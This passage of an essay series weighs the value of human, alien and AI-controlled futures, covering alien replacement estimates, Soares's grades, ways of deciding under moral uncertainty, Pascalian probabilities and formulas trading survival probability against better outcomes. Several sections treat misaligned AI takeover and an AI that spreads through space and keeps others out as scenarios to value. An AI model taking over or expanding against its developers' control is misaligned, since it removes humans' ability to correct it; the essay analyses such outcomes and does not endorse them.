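*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, the fifth essay in the series, gives a best guess of 84% for the first hypothesis and a more cautious figure of 64%. Both figures assume a form of evidential decision theory, which counts what our choices are evidence for as well as what they cause. In a large enough universe, exact copies of us may exist far away, and they would make the same choices we do. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what we cause, other civilizations would recover at most 50% according to one of the underlying models and at most 1% according to the other.

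The choice of theory can greatly change the share of galaxies that others would recover if we died out, even when the facts about aliens stay the same. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be nearly empty or crowded. In the empty one, we could settle 100 galaxies, all of which would go unused without us. In the crowded one, we could settle only 10, and our neighbours would take 9 of them if we died out. If we count only our own galaxies, others recover 9 out of 110 on average, or about 8%. But if the crowded universe also contains a hundred copies of us, our choice there affects 1,000 galaxies, of which others recover 900. The share recovered is then 900 out of 1,100, or about 82%.

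Riché argues that people who are unsure which theory is right should still mostly follow the evidential one, because the number of copies may be enormous. But this reasoning can favor a theory merely because more would be at stake if it were true. The 84% also rests on a rough reading of earlier work. Riché measured areas on a graph from Tristan Cook's simulations and took the 64% from Finnveden's calculations. A new species on Earth could raise the 84% estimate by recovering resources that no alien reaches. But some stars will burn out before anyone arrives, and Riché guesses that such losses would lower the 84% to about 79%.

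The argument for the second hypothesis starts from the principle of mediocrity, which says that if we know of nothing that sets humanity apart from other civilizations, we should expect it to be about as good as they are. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* adds that the civilizations that take most of the universe have won a long series of races. They probably descend from carbon-based life in water and from social animals that lived on land and ate meat, and come from societies that were good at science and trade. The essay acknowledges that it leaves out the arguments on the other side.

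One such argument is that these races select for abilities more than for aims. Eighteenth-century Britain, which was good at science and trade, produced both slave traders and abolitionists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that what we would want after careful thought depends partly on human culture and brains, so a human civilization is more likely to provide it than an alien one. Even if the second hypothesis is true, it doesn't mean the aliens would be good. If a human future would be mediocre, theirs would be about as mediocre.

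### Soares's grades

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tried to grade these futures. He estimated how likely various outcomes would be if humans somehow never built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He thought humans would do rather well if nobody interfered with them, but he gave an 80% chance that they would be displaced, 50% by aliens and 30% by an AI that aliens had built and lost control of.

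The first two columns of figures give his odds as percentages. The last column shows roughly what those odds imply for aliens alone, assuming that every runaway alien AI leaves a universe with almost no experience in it.

| Grade | Humans without superintelligence, left alone | The same humans, if others may displace them | Aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 3% | about 0% |
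| Less, but at least a universe of splendid human civilizations | 68% | 15% | 5% |
| Less, but at least as good as filling it with fairly happy lives of 2022 | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Between that and an empty universe, with much experience | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| The same, with little or no experience | 7% | 42% | 20% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Soares ranked humans with a well-aimed superintelligence above all of these, and a misaligned AI built by humans below the aliens. He suspected that value would drop a lot at each step, from humans with a superintelligence to humans without one, then to aliens, then to the misaligned AI.

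Soares ranks aliens below humans because, like Yudkowsky, he thinks value is fragile, and a species with a different history is unlikely to care about everything a good future needs. The species may also not be conscious. Soares suspects that consciousness is an accident of our evolution, and gives odds of two or three to one that few advanced alien species have it. To show that a process can achieve a lot without thinking, he imagines a time machine that performs random actions and then restarts the universe unless paperclips fill it. The result would be a universe full of paperclips, along with any defences needed to make them, without any planning. He isn't sure that consciousness is necessary for value, though, and thinks we might treasure a strange race of crystals as companions even if they felt nothing.

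Soares expects less of AI than of aliens because developers shape AI differently. Evolution favours creatures that last and leave descendants, and an alien species has probably also had to live in societies. Those pressures gave humans some of their kindness, and they may do the same elsewhere. An AI developer in a race selects for whatever makes the system intelligent fastest. Soares was 90% confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. Barnett's arguments about human training data and machine consciousness count against Soares's low expectations of AI kindness and consciousness. Soares's view on consciousness is also hard to assess because he only hinted at the theory behind it.

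He called the numbers rough and expected some to be inconsistent. They fit poorly with his remark that giving up superintelligence would probably reduce value by orders of magnitude. A 14% chance of at least 95% of the possible value is alone worth 0.13, and even the 3% chance in the second column is worth almost 0.03. He also guessed that aliens would do orders of magnitude worse than humans without superintelligence. If that means a hundred times worse than 0.13, an alien future is worth about 0.001.

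### Multiplying the three factors

After total extinction, *r* is the value that someone else creates with the stars we would have used. It is the product of three factors: the chance that a replacement civilization appears, the share of our resources that it reaches while they are still usable, and the value its future would have if it reached all of them. Suppose the chance is 0.5, the share 0.6 and the value 0.05. Then

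*r* = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.015.

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | *r* |
|---|---|
| Replacement is nearly certain (0.9) | 0.027 |
| Replacement is unlikely (0.05) | 0.0015 |
| It reaches almost everything (0.9) | 0.0225 |
| It reaches only a tenth (0.1) | 0.0025 |
| Its future is worth 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Its future is worth 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Its future is worse than an empty universe (−0.1) | −0.03 |

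Riché's 84% is the average share of resources that others recover, so it already combines the first two factors. Multiplying it by a value of 0.05 gives an *r* of 0.042, while the 1% that is possible under causal decision theory gives 0.0005.

Optimism about the number of aliens can raise *r* by only a limited amount, because neither of the first two factors can exceed 1. In the first case, *r* would be just 0.05 even if both were 1. Informed people differ most about the value factor at the top of the range. Greenblatt estimates that aliens would do 50–90% as well as humans, which makes their future worth 0.25 to 0.45 if a human one is worth 0.5. With the first two factors unchanged, *r* is then between 0.075 and 0.135. That range includes 0.1, where the two policies tie in the opening example, so someone who shares Greenblatt's view of aliens could favour either policy. If we share Soares's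 pessimism instead, *r* is so close to zero that we could treat the universe as empty.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the factors may be correlated. Suppose half of all alien civilizations reach 90% of our resources and create nothing of value, while the other half reach 30% and have a future worth 0.1. The average share is 0.6 and the average value is 0.05, as before. But because the aliens who take the most create no value, the true *r* is 0.0075, half the original figure. Any trait that made a civilization both expand faster and create less value, such as a willingness to strip every star for fuel, would also make *r* lower than the averages suggest.

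### An AI that keeps others out

An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave the universe to aliens or a later species. If it spread through space instead, it would stop a new species from evolving on Earth and keep aliens out of its territory. So if the AI's own future is worth 0, its expansion prevents the 0.015 of value that others would have created. An expanding AI is better than total extinction only if its own future is worth more than *r*.

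In an online discussion of whether unaligned AI has any value, one commenter thought control by a misaligned AI would be considerably better than a universe that nobody ever used. But it would probably be somewhat worse than having no civilization from Earth at all, the commenter thought, because aliens might then use the stars. The commenter attributed about half of the AI's value to bargains it might strike with distant civilizations by predicting what they would do, without contacting them. Another participant thought the AI's future would be worse than an empty universe, partly because they gave special weight to preventing suffering.

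The ranking depends on aliens being fairly likely as well as fairly good. A comment for the *Existential Choices Debate Week* assumed about a 50% chance that aliens could settle most of our region. In that case, an AI civilization would have to be about half as good as an alien one to make up for keeping the aliens out. At 5%, it would need to be only a twentieth as good, and someone who expected even a little value from the AI would prefer it to total extinction.

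Riché accepts that losing the human future may be a small loss if aliens resemble us, but he considers letting a misaligned AI loose strongly negative. Humans and aliens are both evolved civilizations and a misaligned AI is not, so the principle of mediocrity gives no reason to expect similar value from it. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* therefore gives more weight to what Riché calls "Plan B", which is to make an AI less likely to spread through space if alignment fails. For example, developers might give early systems an active preference against settling space and remove it once they were sure they could correct the AI's goals.

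A developer who has failed to give an AI the right goals may also fail to give it the goal of staying at home. An AI with that goal could still kill everyone on Earth, so the plan would protect the aliens' share of the future but not ours. The plan would also backfire if the aliens were likely to spread suffering through space. If their future has a value of −0.1, as in the last row of the table, total extinction is worth −0.03, and a lifeless AI empire that kept them out would be better.

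## How to decide when the ranking of futures is uncertain

A developer who wants an AI to stay at home if alignment fails has to guess how good a civilization aliens would build if they used the stars instead. She may be unsure both what aliens are like and what would make their civilization good, and learning more about aliens would help only with the first question.

### Facts, morals and preferences

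Someone may doubt that a galaxy of machines has any value because she doesn't know whether the machines are conscious, which is a question of fact even if nobody ever finds a way to answer it. Or she may know everything about how the machines work and still not know whether a being without experience can have welfare. This is moral uncertainty, and no measurement of the machines would remove it.

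She may also be unsure what she would want after long thought. If preferring a human future is an optional loyalty, like love of one's home town, there is no moral truth about whether she should have it. But she can still be unsure whether she would keep it after living next door to artificial people for fifty years.

These doubts are sometimes hard to separate. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, crediting Hilary Greaves, notes that uncertainty about whether simulated minds matter could be a doubt about what they experience or something closer to a moral doubt. If it is closer to a moral doubt, we may be reluctant to just multiply a mind's interests by the probability that they count.

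A person can also count one intuition twice when making a decision. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, asked Christiano whether his golden rule towards aliens was part of what he valued or a strategy for getting what he valued. Someone who treats it as both, caring about aliens for their own sake and also cooperating with them in the hope that they will cooperate in return, might be too generous. Christiano answered that he had the intuition before he drew this distinction, and that it would be weaker evidence about his values if decision theory explained it.

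We usually handle uncertainty about facts by averaging the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a machine galaxy is worth 0.5 on the value scale if its machines can have welfare, and 0 if they can't. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that they are conscious and, if they aren't, a 25% chance that they can have welfare anyway. The galaxy's expected value is then 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.35. But the 25% is the probability that a moral theory is true, and philosophers disagree about whether we may average over moral theories as we do over facts.

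### Averaging, picking a favourite, and bargaining

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that we should average across theories whenever we can. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, a person multiplies how strongly each theory favours the option (its choiceworthiness) by how confident she is that the theory is true (her credence), then adds up the results. They observe that many people treated this as the default method although hardly anyone had argued for it.

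Suppose she must choose between a human future, an alien future and an empty one, and takes three moral views seriously.

| View | Credence | Human future | Alien future | Empty future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial welfare | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Human partiality | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |

The human future scores highest by a wide margin, and the alien one scores barely above an empty universe. The main objection to this method is that it treats a point on one view as worth the same as a point on another, and it's unclear what could make that true.

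She could avoid the comparison by following whichever theory she finds most credible. Here that is impartial welfare, so she again chooses the human future. But this ignores her credence in the other theories. If the aliens turned out to be slightly happier, so that their future scored 0.81 on impartial welfare and the human future 0.80, she would have to choose the aliens for a gain of 0.01, despite a 30% credence that this would lose everything of value. She would also be relying on a theory that she herself thinks is probably false. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports Bogosian's related point that when people disagree widely about ethics, a judgement based on a single theory is unlikely to be right.

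The favourite view can also change when nothing important has changed. Suppose she notices that impartial welfare comes in two versions, one about pleasure and one about desires, and gives each a credence of 0.2. Both versions rank the three futures as before. But human partiality and the suffering-focused view are now her joint favourites, and only one of them ranks the human future above an empty one.

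A third method is bargaining. She imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates trade concessions, giving way on issues that matter less to them to get what they want on issues that matter more. This limits each view's influence to its share of the seats, however high the stakes are according to that view. The main objection is that the result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

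In this example, the outcome depends entirely on what happens if the delegates don't reach a deal. If the human future goes ahead by default, the delegates for impartial welfare and human partiality have no reason to give it up. If the default is an empty universe, the suffering-focused delegates have no reason to accept anything else. If the parliament settles deadlocks by drawing a delegate at random, the result is a 70% chance of a human future and a 30% chance of extinction. Few people would call that lottery a sensible compromise, but there is no deal that every delegate would prefer to it.

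### Why the stakes decide the result

Suppose three times as much is at stake under the suffering-focused view, so its scores become −3, −3 and 0. The totals change to −0.2 for the human future, −0.58 for the alien future and 0 for the empty future, which is now the best. This happens even though our confidence in the suffering-focused view and its ranking of the futures stay the same. The empty future ranks above the human future if we multiply the suffering-focused scores by more than about 2.3.

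Ranking the human future above the alien one is safer, because no view prefers the aliens and the gap between the two totals is 0.38 both before and after the change. *Accounting for Context* (2026) discusses a related requirement, the weak Pareto principle, under which a method that combines theories must rank one option above another if every theory does. It proves that some methods break this rule when they adjust credences to the context. If credences differ between options, the combined ranking can favour an option that no view prefers. For example, someone might think of factory farms whenever she considers a human future, and so give the suffering-focused view a credence of 0.6 there and the other two views 0.2 each. The human future then scores −0.2. If she judges the alien future by her original credences, it scores 0.02 and ranks higher.

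It is hard to say which scores for the suffering-focused view are correct, −1 or −3. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains that if a theory's preferences over gambles are consistent, we can represent them with numbers, but multiplying all the numbers by three, or adding ten to each, represents the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise use different numbers for the same temperatures. We can compare those scales by putting both thermometers in the same bucket of ice, but there is no obvious shared reference for comparing the scales of different moral theories.

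Normalising means choosing a common unit by some rule. One rule sets the gap between the best and worst options to 1 on every view. The scores in the table already satisfy this rule, so applying it to the tripled scores would restore the originals. Another rule gives every view's scores the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a method of this kind called variance voting. They think the right method depends on how much information the theories supply. Some theories may only rank options, while others also specify how much better one option is than another, and we can't always compare those amounts between theories.

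| Method | Human future | Alien future | Empty future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap between best and worst | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused stakes tripled | −0.20 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Equal variance | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Both normalising rules favour the human future, but they have a serious weakness because the unit depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add an ideal human future that is ten times as good as the ordinary one on the impartial and partial views, and exactly as bad on the suffering-focused view. To keep every gap at 1, we must divide the impartial and partial scores by ten. The ordinary human future then falls to 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.3 = −0.23, below the empty universe. This happens even if nobody could reach the ideal future, unless we have a reason to leave it off the list.

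Normalising also gives every view equal weight on every question, even questions that matter little on that view. Someone who thinks only people now alive matter may see hardly any difference between futures a million years away. If we scale up the difference she sees to match the one a total utilitarian sees, we misrepresent her view.

### When a doubtful theory takes over

A more natural way to fix the unit is to start from a familiar case where the theories seem to agree. A total utilitarian and someone who cares only about people now alive might both count saving a stranger's life as worth 1. But one estimate is that the future could contain 10<sup>28</sup> people. Securing that future would be worth 10<sup>28</sup> on the total view and at most about eight billion on the other. Even with a 1% credence in the total view, we would have to do almost whatever it recommends. Tarsney observes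 that almost any comparison that looks reasonable in small cases will have this effect when applied to the far future.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. The door to the room on the left is closed, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are behind it. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a theory of strict duties that requires it to save the person it knows is in danger.

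| Choice | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, following a theory it considers almost certainly false. Szabo and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this: discard the most extreme scores at each end before averaging, or choose the option with the highest median, weighting each score by the credence behind it. They prove that the median method is never fanatical, and under it the robot would go left. In the choice between futures, the median is 1 for the human future and 0 for the other two, and multiplying the suffering-focused stakes by three or by a million doesn't change these medians.

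The drawback of this stability is that a 49% credence that an action would condemn billions of people to torture would have no effect on the median as long as the other 51% mildly favoured the action. Szabo and colleagues also assume that all the theories share one scale, so their methods limit the influence of enormous stakes but don't provide a way to measure them.

Christiano responded to fanaticism by giving literal total utilitarianism little weight. He said that only infinite worlds matter under this theory, which doesn't define how to rank them, and he found it unappealing for this and other reasons. Lowering our credence in the theory does not help much if we average across theories, because even a one-in-a-billion credence leaves 10<sup>19</sup> lives on the total utilitarian side. A lower credence helps much more in a moral parliament, which is how Christiano described his own moral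 thinking.

### Valuations that rivals could share

Karnofsky hoped for compromise valuations, meant more for disagreement between people than for one person's doubt. Altruists with different ethics would all act on the same valuations of utopia, dystopia and other futures.

Suppose Ann cares only about the chance of utopia and Ben only about the chance of dystopia. Each can fund one of three projects, and two grants to the same project do twice as much as one.

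| Project | Change in chance of utopia | Change in chance of dystopia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up space settlement | +3 points | +2 points |
| Slow it down | −2 points | −3 points |
| Set up legal protection for digital minds | +2 points | −2 points |

If each follows their own values, Ann pays to speed up settlement while Ben pays to slow it down. Together they raise the chance of utopia by one point and lower the chance of dystopia by one. But if they agree to value a one-point rise in the chance of utopia the same as a one-point fall in the chance of dystopia, legal protection scores 4 and the other projects score 1 each. They then both fund legal protection, and each gets a four-point improvement in the chance they care about.

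Ann could do better still by breaking the agreement. If Ben funds legal protection while she speeds up settlement, the chance of utopia rises by five points and the chance of dystopia doesn't fall. People who share valuations therefore also need to trust each other. Karnofsky thought that a convincing set of valuations could help build trust among people who want the arrival of powerful AI to go well, and he compared the benefit to freeing up huge amounts of money and talent. He also raised the possibility of similar bargains between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's actions.

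He would look for such valuations by first writing down an uncompromising answer, for example that only the odds of utopia matter. He would then write the criticisms most likely to persuade the people who hold it, especially those based on moral uncertainty and gains from cooperation, and see whether they worked. Then he would propose a better answer, look for its faults and try again. He described the study of moral uncertainty as extremely young and guessed that only a handful of academics were doing serious work on it.

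Options that people with rival moral views can accept are also useful to someone undecided between those views. Suppose a human civilization could spend a twentieth of its resources on preventing suffering, and this changed its scores to 0.95 on the impartial and partial views and −0.1 on the suffering-focused one. Its expected choiceworthiness would be 0.635 with the original stakes and 0.575 with the tripled ones. It beats both the ordinary human future and the empty universe if we multiply the suffering-focused scores by anything between about 0.13 and 22. The undecided person doesn't need to know the exchange rate between moral theories to choose this option, but does need to know that the safeguards would work.

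### Waiting for better answers

Delaying the choice may seem wiser. Many writers on the far future hope for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe and thinks carefully before doing anything permanent. In the example with three views, choosing the human future now has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.4. If reflection were certain to reveal which view was correct, humanity could choose the human future in 70% of cases and an empty one in the rest, which would raise the expected choiceworthiness to 0.7.

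People who reflect may still reach the wrong answer. If they identify the better of the human and empty futures with probability *q*, whichever view is correct, reflection is worth 0.7*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*), or *q* − 0.3. It beats choosing the human future now only if *q* is above 0.7. This supports Anthis's objection that waiting assumes our descendants will choose well. Reflection may also need a government strong enough to stop countries from racing to settle the galaxy in the meantime. Karnofsky listed whether and how to set one up among the unsolved problems. Such a government could also become the frozen civilization of the opening example.

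Some decisions determine who will later reflect on how to rank futures. People with an aligned AI could still change their minds about a successor, but if an unaligned AI takes control, the AI will make any later choices. Wei Dai thought this set Christiano's question about good successors apart from most moral philosophy, which can wait until after we solve alignment. An engineer choosing between a risky attempt at alignment and an unaligned AI that might be a good successor needs at least a rough answer before deciding.

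Wei Dai suggested that other questions also lose value with delay. Christiano asked whether he meant that different moral views might need to make deals now, before we learn which of them the facts favour. Such deals resemble insurance. For example, before anyone knows whether aliens are common, people who care about all minds and people who care mainly about humans could agree on how to divide the stars in either case. Once the answer is known, the side it favours has less reason to bargain. Christiano accepted that waiting has this disadvantage but thought it was fairly small.

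### Tiny chances of enormous futures

A person with no moral doubts may still find that her ranking of policies depends on possibilities she thinks very unlikely. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One gives people alive today a total of 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other slightly reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked only on preventing catastrophe for those thousand years, the chance of avoiding it would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by about two in a hundred trillion.

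The benefit lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization that was saved, or another species could have replaced us by then anyway, so our survival would no longer make a difference. Suppose our descendants spread at a tenth of the speed of light and settle 300 million people around each star. Preventing catastrophe is then the better use of the money if the chance of a cancelling event is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If they never leave the solar system, that chance has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year.

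Both results leave the matter open, but both rely on treating uncertain quantities as known. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Tarsney's argument considers giving small probabilities to more favourable assumptions. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years on average, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10<sup>25</sup> lives at a time. Preventing catastrophe then has over a hundred billion times the expected value of helping people today.

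If these assumptions are independent, the chance that they all hold and that the money makes the difference is about 2 in 10<sup>26</sup>. Philosophers call such probabilities Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth any finite sacrifice. Tarsney suggests measuring how much a choice depends on such probabilities by removing the best and worst outcomes, a little more each time, until the ranking changes. On his cautious figures, the ranking might change after we remove a probability of only one in 10<sup>18</sup>. If we are more hopeful about space settlement and what money can do, we might have to remove more than one in a hundred million.

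Ignoring small probabilities is hard to justify, because any cut-off looks arbitrary. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million would never fasten her seat belt for a short trip, though the danger adds up over a lifetime of such trips. Tarsney has developed a more refined rule, which lets us ignore small probabilities in some choices but not when we are already very uncertain about how much value the world contains. He thinks we probably are that uncertain, and so should still give priority to preventing existential catastrophe when doing so has the higher expected value. He adds that other reasonable estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion.

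### When the future has no expected value

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of every option we ever face may be undefined. His argument assumes that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in its lives, and that we should maximise expected value.

The Pasadena game shows how this can happen. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, the outcome is worth 2; if it takes two, −2; if three, 8/3. The payoffs continue to alternate between positive and negative as they grow in size. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Added in this order, the the terms come to about 0.69. If we repeatedly take one positive term and then two negative ones, they come to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total we like.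 The game therefore has no expected value, even though every possible outcome has a finite value.

Wilkinson thinks the distant future may resemble this game. He imagines life spreading to places so far apart that no disaster can reach more than one of them. Each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and the average year of life in these settlements is equally likely to be good or bad. In the simplified version he analyses, a future worth at least a hundred times some very high value is about a tenth as likely as one worth at least that value. Each hundredfold increase in value therefore adds more to the average than the one before, so the good futures contribute an infinite amount. Bad futures pull the average down in the same way, so the average is one infinite sum minus another, which is undefined.

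Wilkinson argues that any probability above zero that his model is correct leaves the overall expected value undefined. The model could be wrong, since endless growth may be impossible or one disaster could destroy every settlement at once, but he replies that we don't know this. He agrees that good and bad lives are probably not equally likely, but an uneven balance doesn't make the expected value finite. If expected value were our only guide, we couldn't say that saving a child was better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals were equally good when the choice between them made no difference to the future.

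The value scale used so far avoids the problem by assuming that there is a best feasible future, worth 1. If there is also a worst one, every policy has an expected value. But someone who values a future by adding up the lives in it can't justify using this scale if they give even slight credence to there being no upper limit on the number of possible lives.

One escape is to become sensitive to risk, so that each further improvement in an already enormous future counts for less. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value instead. His Invariant Value Theory works as follows:

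1. Line up an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, according to their probability.
2. Cut off the same small share of probability from each end, and average what remains.
3. Repeat with smaller and smaller cuts. If the averages approach a number, that number is the option's value.

If good and bad futures balance exactly, the cuts cancel and the value is 0. To compare two options that have no such value, Wilkinson first subtracts one from the other at each point in the line, the median from the median and so on, and applies the same cuts to the differences. An earlier proposal, Relative Expectation Theory, compares options the same way, without the cuts. It can rank saving the child above doing nothing, but not a lower risk of extinction above a higher one. Wilkinson's version can compare options that change the present, the risk of extinction and the quality of the future at once.

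One drawback of the repair is that mixing the same third possibility into two options can change which of them ranks higher, which never happens under expected value theory. Wilkinson answers that any theory that avoids this must violate some other very plausible principle. Critics could also call it arbitrary to cut both ends equally. He replies that no other way of cutting always gives a balanced gamble the value at its centre.

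The repaired theory also makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse. Even the slightest increase in the chance of a long future outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now if that future leans towards good lives, and is worse than any finite loss if it leans towards bad ones. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this implication. He doesn't claim that his model of the future is correct, and his theory might also fail under more complicated models, which would revive the case for being sensitive to risk.

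## How much survival probability a better outcome is worth

If there is a best feasible future and a worst one, every policy has an expected value, and we can calculate how much survival probability to give up for a better outcome. The simplest starting point is a two-number model that MacAskill developed with Philip Trammell and uses in *Better Futures* (2025). Surviving is the probability of avoiding a future with near-zero value, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid one.

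### Two ways to fall short

MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which multiply to an expected value of 0.08. Removing every risk to survival alone would raise the expected value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best one, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

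Reaching the best feasible future for certain would be worth 1, which is 0.92 more than the current expected value. The gains from solving each problem alone add up to only 0.74. The remaining 0.18 comes from having excellent futures in the 20% of cases where humanity now fails to survive, which requires solving both problems.

The table does the same sums for other figures that MacAskill and Trammell consider.

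| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain if survival were certain | Gain if every surviving future were the best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

They put the ratio at around 100 after allowing for their uncertainty. The ratio is above 1 whenever Surviving is higher than Flourishing, so it depends on surviving futures being mediocre. If someone gives humanity a 30% chance of surviving but expects survivors to build a future worth 0.6, the ratio falls below 1, because certain survival would add 0.42 and perfect flourishing only 0.12.

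Which shortfall is better to work on depends on how neglected each is and how hard it is to reduce, as well as on its size. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two factors roughly cancel. People already want to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that a civilization makes good use of distant stars. But Surviving can be easier to make progress on, since a single company can stockpile protective masks, while rights for digital minds would need new laws and perhaps treaties.

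In this model, survival means only avoiding a future of near-zero value, so even a future full of suffering counts as survival and lowers Flourishing rather than the chance of survival. MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but they found that boundary blurry and thought a future without human control could be worth much more than zero. To value human control, we therefore need to bring back *r*, the expected value of the future without it.

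### The exchange rate

Suppose a policy raises *v*, the expected value of the future given survival, by an amount *d*, but lowers *p*, the probability of survival, by an amount *x*. The expected value before the policy is

*pv* + (1 − *p*)*r*,

and afterwards it is

(*p* − *x*)(*v* + *d*) + (1 − *p* + *x*)*r*.

If we subtract the first expression from the second, most of the terms cancel:

change in expected value = *pd* − *x*(*v* + *d* − *r*).

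The term *pd* is the improvement multiplied by the original chance of surviving to enjoy it. The rest is the cost. Each bit of survival probability that we give up replaces the improved future, worth *v* + *d*, with whatever comes after failure, worth *r*. If *v* + *d* is greater than *r*, the policy is worthwhile as long as

*x* < *pd* / (*v* + *d* − *r*).

The right-hand side is the exchange rate, the largest loss of survival probability that the improvement is worth. The table shows examples with *p* = 0.8.

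| Change in *v* | *r* | Largest loss of survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 0 | 0.04 |

When *r* is zero, doubling the value of the future is worth halving the chance of survival. The same improvement justifies giving up more survival probability if the replacement is fairly good, and less if it is terrible. In the last row the future is already close to the best, so even closing half the remaining gap is worth only about four percentage points of survival probability.

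In the opening example, the frozen civilization has a *p* of 0.9 and a *v* of 0.40, while its freer rival has a *v* of 0.55. If *r* is zero, this improvement in *v* is worth giving up at most 24.5 percentage points of survival probability. The looser treaties reduce survival probability by 30 points, so the frozen civilization is the better choice. If *r* is 0.2, the improvement is worth up to 38.6 points, and the looser treaties are better.

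MacAskill's comparison of the two shortfalls also changes if we keep *r*. With his 80% and 10%, certain survival adds 0.2 × (0.1 − *r*), which is 0.02 if *r* is zero, 0.01 if *r* is 0.05, and 0.04 if *r* is −0.1. Perfect flourishing adds 0.72 in each case, which is between 18 and 72 times the gain from certain survival.

### When survival has no price

The formula gives strange answers if *r* is high. Suppose again that *p* is 0.8 and *v* could rise from 0.1 to 0.2, but that aliens would replace us with a civilization worth 0.15. The largest acceptable loss of survival probability is then 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, which is impossible because there is only 0.8 to lose. The result exceeds 0.8 because being certain to fail to survive, worth 0.15, is better than leaving things as they are, worth 0.11. Survival would still be better than replacement after the improvement, because 0.2 is greater than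 0.15.

If the aliens' civilization is worth 0.3, even the improved human future is worse than theirs. Then *v* + *d* − *r* is negative, so lowering the probability of survival raises expected value, and there is no limit on how much to give up. With the improvement, the expected value is 0.22 at an 80% chance of survival and 0.3 at a zero chance.

Greenblatt's estimates can't lead to this result, because he values AI and alien futures at some fraction of a human one. It could follow for someone who expects humans to do badly and thinks other species usually do better. Even that person would not be justified in causing a catastrophe, because killing people to make room for a better species would wrong the people killed. A small error in either *v* or *r* could also reverse the result.

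### What takes the place of survival

Humans can lose control to an AI, or all intelligent life from Earth can end. If *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>E</sub> are the probabilities of takeover and total extinction, and *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>E</sub> are the values of what follows, then

expected value = *pv* + *q*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>A</sub> + *q*<sub>E</sub>*r*<sub>E</sub>.

The *r* in the exchange rate should then be the value of the outcome the policy makes more likely. For example, relaxing the rules on virus research would mostly raise the risk of total extinction, while relaxing those on AI would mostly raise the risk of takeover.

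Suppose *p* is 0.8 and a policy would raise *v* from 0.5 to 0.6. Using two of the earlier estimates, suppose also that an AI takeover has a value of 0.1 and total extinction a value of 0.015. The improvement is then worth losing up to 16 percentage points of survival probability if the added risk comes from AI, and up to 13.7 if it comes from viruses. But takeover might have a value of 0 and total extinction 0.12 if the AI would feel nothing and would keep out aliens who would have used the stars well. The limits would then be 13.3 points for AI and 16.7 for viruses.

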